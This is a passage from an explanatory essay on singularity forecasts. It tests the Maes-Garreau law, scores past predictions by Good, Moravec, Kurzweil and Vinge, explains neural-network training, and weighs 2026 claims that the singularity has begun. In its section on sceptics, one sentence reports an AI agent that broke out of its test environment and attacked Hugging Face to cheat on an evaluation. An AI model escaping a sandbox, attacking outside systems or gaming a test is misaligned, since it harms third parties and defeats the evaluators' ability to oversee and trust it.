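Someone who wants to live forever has a motive to believe that uploading is near, but that motive is not evidence that it is far away. A cancer patient may want a new drug to work, but only a trial can show whether it does. The same reply applies to objections that link the idea to eugenics. Such a history may be a reason to watch what the idea's supporters do with power, but it does not affect how many synapses a brain has or how fast computers improve.

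Supporters and critics of the singularity can keep dismissing each other's views indefinitely by attributing them to personal motives. *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil* (Cannon, 2007) reports that Kurzweil, speaking at a 2007 conference, wondered why some people resist the idea of accelerating change and suggested that it threatens their ways of coping with death.

Motives matter when a forecast rests on the forecaster's judgement. If someone simply states that uploading will arrive in thirty years, readers can't check the claim, so its value depends on how far they can trust the person making it. Moravec's forecast includes arithmetic, which they can check without knowing whether he hoped to be uploaded.

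The simplest version of the charge, that people believe in the singularity because it comforts them, fits some believers badly. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has concluded that continued AI development will by default cause human extinction. Geraci could answer that apocalyptic beliefs have always included destruction, but those beliefs also hold that the faithful will be saved, whereas Yudkowsky expects no one to be saved.

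### Testing the dates

Researchers can test the complaint that forecasters choose convenient dates. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab raised it in a 1993 talk. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had collected public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers, compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy, and found that the two matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data.

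Kelly tried again in 2007 with all the singularity forecasts he could find. He named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, partly after the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed it too. Under the law, people predict that a technology they want will arrive at about the latest date they can still hope to see. Kelly's evidence was weak, because only half of the forecasts fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even though he assumed everyone would live to 100.

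Whether a predicted date falls within the predictor's lifetime can depend on the lifespan assumed. Kurzweil, born in 1948, expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. If he lives to 80, he will miss the first by a year and the second by seventeen. If he lives to 100, the lifespan Kelly uses, he will see both.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) carried out the first substantial test of the law in *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, he and Sotala subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. If the law held, the differences would cluster around zero.

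The predictions did not cluster around the predictors' expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, fell within five years of that date on either side. Dates scattered evenly over the thirty years before and after it would put 18 percent in that range (11 years out of 61). Sotala also made a simpler count, with one prediction per person and an assumed lifespan of 80, in which 19 people expected AI during their lives and 27 expected it later.

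AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another check on a later version of the data. Older forecasters have fewer years left to live, so if the law held strictly, each extra year of age would bring the predicted arrival one year closer, a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, almost zero.

Both tests come from people close to the movement. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at the Singularity Institute, which also hosted AI Impacts for a time. But the data are public, and AI Impacts found a serious mistake in the paper. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet, which invalidated their finding that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. The lifetime test does not use that column.

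Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another suspicion, that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away. Of the 95 dates, 34 lay 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A forecaster who chooses such a date can claim to be working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. This bias would also distort predictions, but it would have more to do with careers than with immortality.

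The tests leave Maes's original claim open, because she studied predictions of uploading and the tests used predictions of human-level AI. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI would not directly save anyone's life, while uploading might, so wishful thinking should show most clearly in forecasts of uploading. The neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey gave a median date of 2125 for the first human emulation, by which time nearly all of them will be dead. But they were sampled from a profession, whereas Maes had collected predictions from people who hoped to be uploaded themselves.

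## How the forecasts turned out once AI arrived without copied brains

Enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events. People who repeat the forecasts often confuse three predictions: when a computer would match the brain's processing power, when a machine would match human intelligence, and when machines would far exceed it.

| Forecast | Hardware equal to a brain | Human-level AI | Superhuman AI or singularity |
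|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | No date | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978": missed | Also 1978: missed |
| Good, 1965 | No date | No date | "more probable than not" before 2001: missed |
| Moravec, 1974 | "about ten years", with an "Apollo scale effort": nobody made the effort | No date | No date |
| Moravec, late 1970s | "about 20 years", with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories: reached in 1996 | No date | No date |
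| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer before 2010: reached by 2004 | "within fifty years": open | No date |
| Moravec, 1998 | "cheap machines in the 2020s": reached in 2025, on graphics chips | By 2040: open | By 2050: open |
| Vinge, 1993 | No date | No date | "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030": open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | $1,000 around 2023: missed by a factor of several hundred | 2029: open | "I set the date for the Singularity" as 2045: open |

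The hardware forecasts have the best record, mostly because of Moravec's. In the late 1970s he thought a brain needed a trillion operations per second. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reached that speed in December 1996. By 1988 he had raised the requirement to ten trillion, which he expected a $10 million machine to reach by 2010. Virginia Tech passed ten trillion in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. Popular summaries often describe his 2010 date as a forecast of human-level AI, but it was only about hardware.

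Turing's forecast, that by about 2000 a computer would fool questioners at least 30 percent of the time, is the easiest to score because he specified a test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had questioners chat with a person and a program side by side for five minutes. The questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, so Turing was about 25 years too early. They also took Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, for the human 56 percent of the time. At 16 bits per number, that model fills

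405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits,

or 6,500 times the storage Turing thought sufficient. It is still well within the range of estimates for the brain that he started from.

Human-level AI has no agreed test, so many entries in its column remain open. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems in mathematics. Models remain weaker at deciding what is worth investigating. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027. If that happens, human-level AI will have arrived within Vinge's window and slightly earlier than Kurzweil's forecast of 2029.

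### The route that worked

The AI of 2026 runs on large artificial neural networks. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs x by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is one more adjustable number. The weights start out random. To train a language model, developers run it on text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its error is

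L = −ln p.

Raising p from 25 to 50 percent cuts the error from 1.39 to 0.69. A method called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the training program adjusts every weight accordingly:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Repeated over trillions of words, these adjustments produce a model that can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct.

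Much of the technology behind this AI was old by the time it succeeded. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made backpropagation widely known in 1986. In 2012 Hinton and two students used it to train a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Their network won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Network design had also improved with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets a network relate each word in a text directly to the others, and it suits hardware that does many calculations at once.

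No scan of a brain supplied any of the weights or the design.

### What the networks owe to neuroscience

The basic unit of an artificial neural network comes from a simplified picture of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The networks that first succeeded with images also drew on the structure of the cat's visual cortex, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells that respond to edges in one small patch of the scene and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a program in 1980, and Yann LeCun later trained similar networks with backpropagation.

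Backpropagation, the training method, owes much less to the brain. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected in 1989 that neurons have no known way to send detailed error signals backwards along their connections. Neuroscientists have since proposed ways the brain might approximate backpropagation, but they haven't established that it uses any of them. The transformer grew out of work on machine translation, and its "attention" mechanism shares little with human attention beyond the name. Language models also train on far more words than people hear. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion word fragments, or some 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

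Sometimes AI research also helped explain the brain. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, drawing on studies of animal learning, developed a method in which a program learns from the difference between the reward it predicts and what follows. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and two colleagues used this method to explain recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys, which fire much as the method's error signal would.

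AI did draw on neuroscience, but only for a few general ideas. Most were decades old by the time they proved useful, and none required a connectome.

### Good's networks and Kurzweil's scanners

Of the early forecasters, Good came closest to the right method. In 1962 he proposed "random-looking, if not actually partly random" networks, which people would train by demonstration and reinforcement. Modern developers also start with random weights, then train the network on examples and later with rewards. Good thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if machines could translate almost perfectly, because both depend on a deep analysis of meaning. The two abilities arrived together in the same models, although nobody supplied the models with such an analysis. He also suggested that people would say a machine had made a judgement when its designers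 did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and designers now lack that full understanding for nearly everything a language model does.

I. J. Good's subassembly theory and radio-linked neurons played no part in the AI that arrived. He expected lizard-level intelligence to come before language, but language came early, and moving about in the physical world has proved harder. The language models of 2023 closely match what he predicted if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling. He described a machine that could translate and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of its work would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards".

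Kurzweil's predicted route to AI fared worse, since the brain scanners he relied on contributed nothing to the software. The biological inspiration for neural networks predates his books and did not come from reverse-engineering regions of the brain. The networks do loosely fit his later position, because by 2011 he was asking only for "biologically inspired" methods.

In 1998, Moravec predicted part of the change. He expected all kinds of learning to matter more as computers became more powerful, as had already happened with programs that read print. These programs used hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at about 10 MIPS. At 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared, and the best of them soon learned everything from examples.

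### A good date for bad reasons

If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will have named the year three decades ahead. How much credit that deserves is partly a question of luck. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. If those dates had been scattered evenly over sixty years, about

95 × 7/60 ≈ 11

of them would have fallen within three years of whichever year turned out to be right. Some forecaster was always going to look prescient.

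A better test is whether each forecaster's reasons would have helped readers know what to expect. A reader who accepted Kurzweil's reasons in 2005 would have followed progress in brain scanning, seen by 2020 that it was far from supplying the software, and given up on the 2029 forecast just as AI was speeding up. Moravec's reasons would have led the same reader to follow the price of computing instead and be roughly right about what to expect.

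The best defence of Kurzweil is that he shared Moravec's premise that cheap computing would lead to the software by one route or another. The 2012 contest partly supports that premise, since an old method began to win once there was enough computing power and data, but the plan to copy the brain failed. Even Moravec misjudged the economics. Companies now spend billions on the kind of machine he thought too expensive, because one trained network can serve millions of users. He had foreseen that makers would copy a trained program into many robots, but he didn't apply that to the question of cost.

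Good had nearly the reverse record. He got the method roughly right, but his date was about half a century too early. An engineer in 1962 could have learned more from him than from a forecaster who got the year right, but his forecast would have badly misled a government planning for the 1980s.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Since 2025 several heads of AI companies have said that the singularity is under way. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI. In July 2026 he dropped the qualification and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

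In January 2026, Elon Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to a point of no return, according to LaPresse (2026). Later that month, he described a social network for AI agents as "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used a more careful phrase, closing a Google event in May with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he used the word to mean "the era that we're in". At Stanford he described this as a judgement people would make ten years later (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

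Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, said that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He cited the output of Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and work on famous mathematical problems such as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. He also cited viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Clark acknowledged that he is both describing these events and helping to cause them.

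Altman's essay best fits the singularity in the sense of accelerating change. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That would have been just as true in 1925, so his account doesn't distinguish being in the singularity from approaching it. A measurable change of pace would be better evidence, and the payments company Stripe offers some. Its founders told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. According to Kahn, the number of companies incorporating through one of its services more than doubled, and sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year. But in census data, the growth is in one-person firms, which are up 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI has evidently made it easier to start a business alone, but that falls short of transforming an economy. A count of firms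 also overstates the added output when people leave jobs to work alone.

Clark quoted Vinge's line about models that people must discard, then told his audience what to expect over the coming years, which suggests that his own models still work. His working definition of the singularity, progress so fast "that it is hard for humans to keep up", is also weaker than Vinge's. Mathematics comes closest to meeting it. Some mathematicians told Kahn that people would need months or years to work through and understand OpenAI's proofs. But they can still say roughly what that work will involve, so it falls short of Vinge's singularity, a future that nobody could describe.

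The **intelligence explosion** is the meaning of "singularity" with the most evidence behind it, since AI already does a substantial share of the research at Anthropic. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. The machine I. J. Good described, better than any person at every intellectual activity, doesn't exist yet. The process he described could still start without it, because a machine only needs to be good at designing AI.

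### The sceptics of 2026

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Altman and Musk by going through the definitions one at a time. He pointed out that people can still switch the systems off, that nobody has merged with a machine, and that some companies that had boasted of replacing staff were hiring again. He judged that current systems could do at most two of ten tasks that he thought an AI as good as the best humans should manage. He wrote before OpenAI posted its mathematics in October, so that count may be out of date. He also observed that none of the executives, as far as he knew, had said what they meant by the singularity, and that point has held up better.

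In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity because the AI had not set its own goals. He described the incident fairly, but none of the three meanings of "singularity" requires a machine to choose its own goals. An intelligence explosion could take place entirely in pursuit of goals that people had set.

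Other sceptics accept that AI is speeding up AI research but dispute what will follow. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that this is not evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a machine that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from outside AI research, which faster programming cannot supply. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often run together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Someone can accept the first and doubt the others. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, treats AI as a "normal technology" unless a discontinuity appears.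 In his keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement.

The "foothills" claim withstands these objections most easily, and Marcus himself called it "safer". It is safer because nobody can check it yet. It can be confirmed only if the singularity later happens.

### AI as the way to emulation

Merkle, Chalmers and Hanson all considered the possibility that emulation would come before other kinds of AI. Many people now expect AI to come first and make emulation possible. Kelly had noticed this hope among believers in 2007, and by 2026 it had a practical basis.

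Software for interpreting brain scans automatically had no mass market in 2008, but it improved because companies spent heavily on image recognition for other purposes and neuroscientists adapted the results to trace neurons. The AI boom also paid for the hardware used in brain simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and that simulations of mammal brains are limited mainly by memory and the speed of links between chips rather than by processing power. The software that calculates how each weight affects a network's error during training can also be used to adjust a brain model until its activity matches a recording.

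Researchers lack the data they need to simulate brains. Very different settings of a brain model can produce the same activity, so watching a brain is often not enough to tell which settings are right. Researchers also have to interfere with the brain, for example by switching chosen neurons on and off with light, and record what changes. A more capable AI could choose those experiments well, but somebody would still have to carry them out on living animals.

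If AI no longer needs a copied brain, emulation research needs other reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues give three.

The first is basic science. A faithful model would let researchers observe every neuron at once, repeat an experiment exactly and remove any part at will. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that such access might explain little. They used neuroscientists' methods to study a simulation of the 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and found some whose loss stopped only the game *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors were not specific to the game, and the methods revealed little about how the chip works. An emulation would supply the missing data, but researchers would still need better ways to analyse it.

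Doctors could also try treatments for brain disorders on a model before trying them on patients, which might save time and money. However, drugs act on molecules, which a model that tracks only pulses and synapses leaves out. A test of antidepressants might need the chemical detail of the lower levels of the 2008 roadmap. Cruder models are already reaching hospitals. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille uses scans to build a model of an epilepsy patient's brain, treating each region as a single unit, to help surgeons find where seizures start. French hospitals have tested this model in a clinical trial. It is a simulation and far from an emulation. A model good enough to reproduce severe depression would raise an ethical problem, because it might also suffer from it.

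The third reason is AI safety, since an AI with an architecture like a human brain's might be easier to align with human values. Chalmers had a similar hope for emulations of particular people, who would bring their values with them. A brain-like architecture alone gives much less reason for hope, because people with ordinary brains have held very different values, some of them terrible. Nick Bostrom added in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that partial knowledge of the brain might allow developers to build a brain-inspired AI before anyone could copy a whole person, and that such an AI need not have human motives.

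Timing may be the greater difficulty. Schons's optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s, two decades later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for when machines will surpass the best human researchers. A mouse emulation might come sooner, but it would have a mouse's values rather than human ones.
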